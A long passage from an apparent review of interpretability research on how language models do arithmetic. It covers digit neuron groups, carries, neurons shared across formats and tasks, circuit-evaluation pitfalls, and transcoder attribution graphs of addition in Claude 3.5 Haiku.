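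These results are for pairs that share the first number. Rates were similar for pairs that share the second number, and the lowest was 3.5%, for tens when Llama-3-70B did subtraction.

Llama-3-70B's rates are low more because its groups have weak control over their own digits than because they affect other digits. Swapping its units group in additions lowered the probability of the original answer by only 36.9 points, but 23.2 of those points went to the intended answer, a higher proportion than in Llama-3-8B. OLMo 2 7B had the opposite problem, as swapping its units group added 27.8 points to the probability of the intended answer and 11.3 points to that of the answer with only the hundreds digit changed.

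The researchers chose the best of seven cut-offs for each group, apparently using the same pairs they used to measure the rates, so the rates are probably slightly too high. They don't report swapping random groups of the same size, which would be a useful control because the groups are so large. But the three groups partly serve as controls for one another, because swapping each one mainly changes its own digit.

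A fourth model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, writes one digit per token, so at the equals sign it has to produce only the hundreds digit. Its hundreds group included 70–90% of the neurons in each layer after the operands arrived, and the model had no units group. This makes it a poor test of whether the groups are separate.

### What happens to the carry

A mechanism with fully independent digits would get many sums wrong, because 7 + 5 in the units column changes the tens digit. *Modular Arithmetic* tests this in Llama-3-8B. The researchers swapped the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The model should then answer 582 if the units group also passes on the carry, or 572 if it supplies only the digit. Answers of the second kind gained far more probability. Swapping in the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 likewise favoured 528 over 628. The researchers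 infer that other parts of the model probably handle carries.

The tens neurons might also compute carries themselves from the units digits of the operands. The model would still answer 572, because these neurons kept their activations from 347 + 231, which has no carry. One could check this by inserting the tens group's activations from 347 + 235 = 582 into 347 + 231. The two sums have the same tens digits, so only a carry could change the tens digit of the answer. An answer of 588 would show that the tens group includes the carry, and 578 would suggest that it doesn't. The selection method also makes carry neurons harder to find, because a neuron that responds only to carries would not vary on prompts without them.

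Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can add digit by digit and still handle carries. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers, with one token per digit, and writes the answer from left to right. Three attention heads supply the information it needs for the thousands digit. The first adds the two thousands digits without any carry, the second checks whether the hundreds digits add up to exactly 9 or to 10 or more, and the third checks whether the tens produce a carry. On sums without carries, averaging out the first head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

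This model fails on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000. The thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds, but the heads do not attend to digits that far away.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, and included many sums in the training data where a carry passes through a chain of columns. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. In their account, these models classify each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or uncertain, which means its digits add up to 9. For 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, and the units (5 + 8) produce a carry. This carry makes the tens produce one, and then the hundreds, so the answer begins with 1.

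They tested this account in detail in four models. When they swapped activations that differed only in the deciding carry, just the digit that depended on that carry changed. Several heads delivered the carry, and no single head was necessary. The carry is therefore distributed across heads but still modular. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division in other small models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second finds and applies the carries.

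Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models work this way, and the evidence from such models is much weaker. Kruthoff calls his evidence from three 7-billion-parameter models suggestive. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carries, with different heads for carries of different lengths. By intervening in Mistral 7B, they raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. This fits the idea that models handle carries outside the digit groups, which contain only MLP neurons, but writing a long answer digit by digit is a different task from producing 578 in one step.

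Models that write from left to right also have to anticipate carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that these models look only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for longer lists.

Probes can detect carries in large models but don't show how the models use them. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes could identify the carry in each column of a three-digit sum almost perfectly by layer 19. Other probes could read the answer almost perfectly by the same layer, so the carry signal might be a by-product of the answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an invented carry, which assumes that the model adds the digits within each column correctly.

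### Digit groups made of rules of thumb

*Modular Arithmetic* links rules of thumb to digit circuits in a small exploratory analysis of the highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3-8B. One neuron in the units group responds to even results. Another, in the hundreds group, responds to results from 900 to 999, which are the three-digit numbers with 9 as the hundreds digit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support for units neurons, although it did not set out to test the digit account. The study estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the answer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, including sums with carries. For each final digit, it found a neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. For example, the best neuron for sums ending in 1 contributed more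 to a random sum ending in 1 than to a random sum with a different ending 99.9% of the time.

The tens neurons had noisier patterns, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the approximate size of the sum. The same could be true of many of the hundreds neurons in Llama-3-8B. Among three-digit answers, the hundreds digit is almost equivalent to approximate size, so the Fisher score can't distinguish neurons that track the digit from neurons that track size. Some of the evidence for separate digits might therefore reflect an exact units digit combined with an estimate of size, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

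Editing far fewer neurons can also control digits. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, started with the 320 neurons that had the largest effect on addition in Llama-3-8B. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while doing the same to 320 random neurons had no effect. For each possible digit in each column, they trained a classifier to rank these neurons by importance. To change a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and gave the top 50 for 7 their average activation on sums ending in 7. Such edits succeeded in 81.4% of cases for units and 68.1% for tens.

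These neurons form thirty overlapping groups, one for each digit in the units, tens and hundreds columns. Each group has 50 places, which makes 1,500 places for 320 neurons, so a neuron belongs to nearly five groups on average. Changes between nearby digits also worked better than changes between distant ones. Turning a final 0 into a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 succeeded only 29.9% of the time. Du and colleagues suggest that this may come from the helix, on which nearby digits have similar positions. They also found that setting the neurons for one digit to zero slightly reduced accuracy on other sums. They attribute this drop to superposition but did not test that explanation, and neurons shared between digits would be enough to cause it.

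Some neurons reappear across these studies. Neuron 10,436 in layer 28 promotes sums ending in 7 in both Llama-3-8B, which Du and colleagues studied, and the later version of the model that Arora and colleagues studied. An automatic description of what activates it in ordinary text mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. The neuron may have related roles in sums and in ordinary text, so it could belong to a units group without working only on arithmetic.

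The digit account and the rules-of-thumb account therefore mostly describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. A neuron for even results and a neuron for results ending in 7 implement separate rules, but both can help produce the units digit. In the swap experiments, replacing all the units neurons together often changed only the units digit. The rules alone don't imply this, and the swaps would have failed far more often if most rules had mixed units, tens and hundreds.

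Some rules mix columns, such as "between 150 and 180", which restricts the hundreds and tens digits together. Using the method of Nikankin and colleagues, Du and colleagues could match only 66 of their 320 neurons to a single digit of the result. In Llama-3-8B's additions without carries, one can often change a digit separately, particularly the units or hundreds, but the neurons involved are not cleanly divided by column.

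### Addition and subtraction neurons

*Modular Arithmetic* also compares the neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B. Averaged over layers 15 to 24, the two operations shared 19% of their 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each layer for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. The researchers conclude that the two operations use mostly different neurons. The overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 100 neurons would typically share fewer than one.

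The published figures probably understate the overlap. In layer 16, the lists for tens share four neurons whether their stated length is 50 or 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, so at least one of the lists must be much shorter than stated. The overlap also varies greatly between layers. For hundreds, it is 45% in layer 20 and zero in layer 24.

Small transformers show much more sharing between addition and subtraction. Quirke and colleagues copied an addition model into a larger one, then trained the larger model on both operations. In one example with 48 copied nodes (attention heads or MLP layers at particular token positions), 42 were active in addition and 40 in subtractions with positive answers, so at least 34 served both. Many nodes that had added two digits learned to subtract them as well. Models trained on both operations from the start also developed shared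 nodes. A shared MLP layer can still contain different neurons for each operation, so these results don't contradict the low overlap in Llama-3-8B.

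## Components shared across operators, prompt formats and language tasks

A neuron in layer 27 of Llama-2-7B promotes "+" and "plus", but also "-" and "minus". Rai and Yao (2024) give it as an example of a somewhat polysemantic neuron in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, which studies how the model solves school word problems with written-out reasoning. They collected the most active neurons in each layer, kept those whose vectors promote several words for a concept such as addition, and asked GPT-4 to confirm the match. This gave 113 neurons for seven concepts. Adding noise to all 113 cut the model's accuracy from 16.8% to 4.5%, while adding noise to 113 random neurons cut it to 11.4%.

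This doesn't show what the layer-27 neuron does by itself. The neuron promotes names of operations, not numbers, so it may help the model write "21 - 15" without helping it compute the answer, 6. One could also say the neuron has a single function, signaling that a plus or minus sign should come next.

A component that serves several tasks may perform one function that all of them need. The neuron for results from 150 to 180, for example, could be equally useful in additions, subtractions and word problems. This kind of sharing is what a good module does, like a subroutine that many parts of a computer program call. The component may instead do unrelated jobs, as it would if the same neuron also fired for French plurals and promoted their endings. Only this second case is polysemantic in a sense that suggests entanglement.

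Counting shared components can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures how much is shared but not what the shared components do. This limit applies to the earlier figures for operators, such as the 45% of important neurons said to be unique to each operator and the low overlap between digit neurons for addition and subtraction.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* comes closest to testing whether models reuse a single function. The researchers posed the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems to Llama-3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The details below are for Llama-3-8B, and the smaller models showed similar trends.

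For each operator and format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect at the last position, using 100 prompts that the model answered correctly. The overlap between the three lists was greatest at 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Three random lists would overlap more as they grew longer, so this peak suggests that the most important neurons are also the most widely shared.

The researchers then tested the neurons common to all three lists in two ways. In the keep-only test, they replaced the activations of all other neurons in these layers with averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it rose more slowly. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, and faithfulness fell quickly. Knocking out the same number of randomly chosen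 neurons had little effect.

The researchers defined zero faithfulness using a baseline with every attention head and MLP neuron ablated, but the keep-only test leaves the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. Even a useless set of late neurons might therefore score above zero, which is why the comparison with random neurons is important. The shared neurons did better than random ones for every operator and format, so they matter, but the test doesn't show that the whole route from prompt to answer is shared.

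The researchers tested problems that the model solved in one format but not another, such as a subtraction it got right as a word problem but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%. Copying from code was less reliable and worked less well with larger sets of neurons, perhaps because those sets include neurons that behave differently in code.

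Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost no errors. The researchers also describe a mismatched control, in which the copied activations come from a different sum, but they discuss results only for the random control. The mismatched control is more informative because it can show whether the neurons carry a specific answer or something more general, such as a signal to calculate. If they carry a specific answer, activations from 30 + 12 would make the model answer 42 to another sum, rather than solve that sum correctly.

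The researchers conclude that the model fails in one format because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. Their result shows only that the late neurons can write an answer in the same way in either format. Each neuron's vector is fixed, so a set of activations that promotes 158 after a word problem will also promote 158 after symbols, and copying them probably supplies a finished answer. The result doesn't show why the failed run went wrong. Its attention heads may have delivered the wrong numbers, for example, or an earlier layer may have misread the operator.

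Attention may well differ between formats. The related-work section of *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which identified a small set of attention connections that carry the operands to the last position. These connections were enough for direct sums but failed on word problems and code, which seem to need additional components to interpret the prompt. Both papers' findings can hold if a model collects the numbers differently in each format but produces the answer with many of the same neurons. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first at which a linear classifier could read the answer with over 50% accuracy, whichever format the sum was in.

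The researchers also checked whether the shared neurons keep the same function across formats. They labelled the neurons separately in each format, using the rules of Nikankin and colleagues, and grouped the rules into families such as "result range" or "operand modulo". For addition, 54% of the labelled neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with 20–25% for the other operators. Shuffling the labels between neurons gave about 5% for addition and 1–2% for the others, so the agreement is far above chance.

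Two things weaken this evidence. The families are broad, so a neuron could respond to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 700 to 750 in code and still count as a match. The test for rules about results also depends partly on the neuron's vector, which is the same in every format, so some agreement is almost inevitable. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for that. Comparing each neuron's activations on the same sums in all three formats would be a more direct test.

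### Shared neurons and correct answers

Models often solve a sum in digits but fail on the same sum in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* examines whether these failures are related to how much of the circuitry is shared between formats. The researchers tested 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The sums had two or three terms, each with two or three digits.

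They compared each prompt with a version with the signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the first version over its answer to the second, and took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit. Because they used the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, they could find a circuit even in a format where the model got most answers wrong.

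| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons with the digit circuit than expected by chance.

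The digit circuit also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. For each sum written in words, the researchers added up the estimated contributions of the circuit's neurons. In English, a higher total was associated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Answers were nearly always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it contributed a lot. When the researchers measured the contributions by patching instead of estimating them, the correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language.

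A simpler method, which also doesn't require the correct answers, is to measure how uncertain the model is about its next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did for English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more for Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%).

Low overlap may also be a result of failure rather than its cause. A model that can't parse Italian number words has no correct operands to pass on, so its arithmetic neurons can't function as usual. Another result makes this more plausible. The researchers chose sums so that Llama-3.1-8B was right on 80% of them in every format, then found a new circuit for each format. Each circuit predicted correctness in all the other formats, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They interpret this as evidence of one arithmetic circuit that different formats engage to different degrees.

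That also helps explain why the circuits in the repair experiments looked more alike. The researchers in those experiments located neurons using only sums the model had solved, whereas the averages in the table include many it got wrong.

### Arithmetic and language

An arithmetic module would be expected to reuse neurons for the same sum in several formats. Neurons shared between sums and grammar would be better evidence that components do unrelated jobs. Kisako and colleagues looked for such sharing in five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their ten tasks included three-term calculations such as 2 × 12 + 3, written in digits and in words. Other tasks required the model to spell out the same expressions without calculating, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, choose a pronoun, or name a category (roses are a kind of flower).

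They compared circuits by the overlap between their edges and by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. The two measures can disagree. Take a sum circuit and a grammar circuit that share 20 of their 100 edges, an overlap of 0.11. Suppose that on a sum the full model scores the right answer 4 logits above the answer to the comparison prompt, and 4 logits below it when given that other prompt. With only the grammar circuit intact, the two answers tie. Cross-task faithfulness is then

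$$\frac{0 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.5$$

The grammar circuit recovers half the performance on sums although four fifths of its edges are different, which can happen if the 20 shared edges carry most of the information. Conversely, two circuits that share 80 of their 100 edges have an overlap of 0.67, but one may fail completely at the other's task if it lacks a single essential edge.

The table gives cross-task faithfulness for Llama-3.1-8B circuits, each made up of the top 2.5% of edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task it was tested on.

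| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb | Pronoun | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Verb | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Pronoun | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
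| Category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words were almost interchangeable and had a relatively high edge overlap. The circuits for calculating and for spelling out the same expressions had less in common. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends more on the ability a task requires than on the symbols in the prompt, which agrees with the evidence for shared neurons across formats.

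They also conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The table supports this in one direction, since the circuits for sums are nearly useless for pronouns and categories. The support is weaker in the other direction, because the category circuit scores 0.34 on sums in digits, more than half the arithmetic circuit's own score of 0.58. In Qwen3-8B the corresponding scores are 0.29 and 0.60, and in Gemma-2-2B they are 0.09 and 0.41.

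A score of 0.34 is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how well a random 2.5% of edges would do. They suggest that a few influential edges may carry information for many tasks, and caution that low overlap doesn't imply strong independence. Such edges might be general-purpose connections, such as those that bring information to the last position, rather than arithmetic components that language tasks also use.

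Circuit size also affects the result. Spelling out is an easy task, so its circuit may not need 2.5% of the edges, and the surplus could be what lets it do sums. In Qwen3-8B, when the researchers kept only as many edges as each task needed for a faithfulness of 0.85, arithmetic and language separated more clearly. For the calculation circuit, 2.5% is too few edges. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share recovers 0.98 of the spelling task but only 0.58 of the sums, which is further evidence that arithmetic is distributed over many components.

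Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for two parsing tasks could not do each other's tasks well, although they had expected the most sharing between these tasks. One task was to identify which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for parsing expressions was also poor at calculating them, scoring 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that the models may not calculate an expression step by step in the order people learn at school.

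None of this establishes that arithmetic and language are independent. Cross-task faithfulness measures whether the circuit for one task is enough to perform another. Testing independence would require removing the language circuit and checking whether the model can still do sums, then doing the reverse. Kisako and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from a 2005 study of patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still calculate, but did not carry out the corresponding removals in the models.

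Their method can also miss components that both tasks use, because it finds only edges whose activity differs between a prompt and its comparison prompt. An edge that helps the model recognise an English sentence would behave in much the same way on both prompts, so it would appear in neither circuit even if both tasks depended on it.

### Averages that mix mechanisms

These comparisons assume that each task has one circuit. The usual method scores every component on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the components with the highest averages. If one component scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and another does the reverse, both average 0.5. Both may end up in the circuit even though the model never uses them together. A component that scores 1 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages only 0.05, so the method may leave it out even if it is essential for those prompts.

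Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. One mixture, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined addition problems with a memory task in which the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must say what one box contains. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits made from the top 5% of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
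|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks about as well as each separate circuit does its own, but 15% of its edges appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, and a circuit can look entangled merely because the researcher averaged over different kinds of prompt.

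Rai and colleagues tested whether ordinary datasets for one task contain such mixtures. They made variants of four tasks and tried each variant's circuit on comparable variants of the same task. Across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. Those seven pairs, the clearest cases, came from the box task and indirect object identification. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary".

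Arithmetic gave much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested it in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using additions with two or three numbers and several ways of wording the question. Across the five pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs and in one direction for two. In one of those two, the circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but not vice versa. Adding three numbers may require everything that adding two does, and more.

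As a remedy, they also propose grouping prompts by the edges each prompt relies on before looking for a circuit. This separated different tasks perfectly and was useful for the seven clearest pairs within a task. For the other pairs, including all the arithmetic ones, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random groups.

Their circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, so they don't show differences between neurons, which are likely to matter for sums. Nikankin and colleagues studied the 3,200 neurons per operator that were most important on average over 100 prompts. But Pythia-6.9B failed at nearly every sum after losing just 25 neurons per layer matched to that sum. A single sum may therefore depend on far fewer neurons than the full list suggests, and some of the apparent spread of the computation comes from pooling many sums.

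Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt avoids averaging. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by identifying which earlier components cause an attention head to attend where it does, and what information each one passes on. On indirect object identification, they found that GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on small changes in wording. When they posed the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the information passing between them was often specific to a language.

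Counting shared components can be a misleading measure of sharing, because two prompts can use the same attention head to carry different things. Franco and colleagues evaluated their circuits on tasks involving indirect objects, pronouns and a comparison of numbers, none of which requires computing a sum. Since their method explains attention, it would probably reveal more about how operands reach the equals sign than about how MLP neurons combine them there.

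### Errors that circuits leave out

Averaging can make a mechanism look more entangled than it is. Judging a circuit only by its correct answers can make the mechanism look less entangled, because the circuit may leave out components that interfere with the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

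The clearest results come from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Four circuits, one found by hand and three by automatic methods, gave the same answer as the model on 97–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11–42% of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced just 15% of the model's errors. Because the task has only two possible answers, the circuit answered the other 85% correctly.

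Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added attention heads at 63 chosen positions to the circuit. This raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of these heads carried information about the object being given, such as a bone, even though the object should not affect who receives it. When the researchers replaced the information these heads read from the object with information from a prompt about a snack, the circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of 137 errors. The original circuit had left out this interference from an irrelevant word.

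Agreement on errors is not always low. Some errors are close calls, in which a slight change to the model could reverse the answer. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, some of the gaps shrank, but the gaps for indirect objects remained. In some settings, circuits for another task, completing code documentation, reproduced errors about as well as correct answers.

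Zhang and colleagues included subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B but examined the causes of errors in detail only for indirect objects. They left out addition because the model made just seven mistakes on the test prompts. A weaker model or larger numbers would produce more errors. Sums are well suited to studying errors because the way an answer is wrong can be informative. GPT-J's most common mistakes, for instance, are off by exactly 10. A proposed addition circuit that answered those sums correctly would be missing whatever causes the mistake. If it gave the same wrong answers as GPT-J, that would be better evidence that it includes the model's real mechanism than another high score on sums the model gets right.

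## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in learned features

When features lie at an angle to the neurons, as with the two rotated arrows in the opening example, a researcher can separate them by changing the units of description, without changing the model. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024, and addition became one of their clearest cases. In the new units, the model appears to solve 36 + 59 by working out the last digit exactly and the size of the answer roughly. Later studies of other models found that many such units are close copies of neurons, which makes it less certain how much of this clarity comes from the new units.

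### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its input is one of the model's internal vectors, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer. An encoder scores each of many learned features and sets most of the scores to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's fixed vector and adds up the results. Training pushes the output to match the input while keeping few features active. Without the limit on active features, a network with more features than dimensions could copy the input perfectly using features that mean nothing.

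Some researchers limit the number of active features by adding a penalty to the training error. Others keep only the k highest scores (TopK), or only the scores above each feature's own threshold (JumpReLU).

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation because it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, using learned features instead of neurons.

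For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

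and training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output. In the second term, $a_i$ is the activation of feature i, $d_i$ contains what the feature writes to all layers, and λ and c are constants. This penalty rises quickly as a feature becomes active and then levels off, so it roughly counts the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

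### Drawing a graph of influences

Ameisen and colleagues then work out how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. To simplify this, they fix two parts of the model at their values on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from, and the rescaling of vectors between layers. They also add "error nodes" containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the final output matches the real model's exactly.

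The input to each feature is then a plain sum, and the contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. If s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, for example, s adds 2 to the input of t. An attribution graph has an arrow for each of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs.

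The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To label the features, the researchers recorded each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Like the neuron grids of Nikankin and colleagues, these recordings show exactly what a feature does within that range.

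On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On a second, approximate path, features for the rough size of each number activate a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision.

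Together, the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate only has to be off by less than 5, since any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. No separate step has to carry a one from the units to the tens, because the estimate is based on the full size of both numbers.

The lookup features have a mathematical explanation. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the total is $p(a) + q(b)$, where one part depends on the first number and the other on the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but

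$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Lookup features for particular combinations have to come first, and a later feature can add them together.

Ameisen and colleagues write that this limit applies to the model's neurons as well as the transcoder. It does not apply to the Llama models, whose neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream. A transcoder trained on a Llama model would still need lookup features, even if one of the model's neurons did the same computation in a single step.

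The researchers could also trace how rules about the operands feed rules about the answer, which Nikankin and colleagues had not done for Llama-3-8B. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for sums ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to a "bag of heuristics". Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, are not well described as waves.

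### Reversing features to test the paths

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their original activations and measured how the other features and the answer changed.

Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong units digit. The 8 matches 9 + 9 = 18, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits.

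Reversing the features for the operands' rough size suppressed the approximate path and did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers reversed the 6 + 9 lookup features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the remaining paths still give the sum's approximate value but no longer determine its last digit.

These results meet much of the standard for a modular mechanism, since each path kept working when the other was disturbed. Lindsey and colleagues call addition a particularly clear case of modularity. However, the approximate path covers everything except the last digit, whereas the method taught in school handles each column separately.

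The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is narrower than the evidence for separate digit groups in Llama-3-8B, because the published interventions on Haiku's sums concern one example, while the Llama evidence came from 200 pairs of sums. Reversing a feature is also a stronger intervention than removing it and may push the model into states that never occur normally. The researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a better way to test whether a feature can affect the answer than to measure how much it normally does.

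### A lookup feature in texts without sums

The 6 + 9 lookup feature also fires in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature fired where the model had to predict the minute that period ended, 45. It also fired in a table of costs that rose by about 9,000 per row, just before the figure that followed 26,880.

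The best-tested example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. The graph for this prompt contained five features from the graphs for plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for those founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

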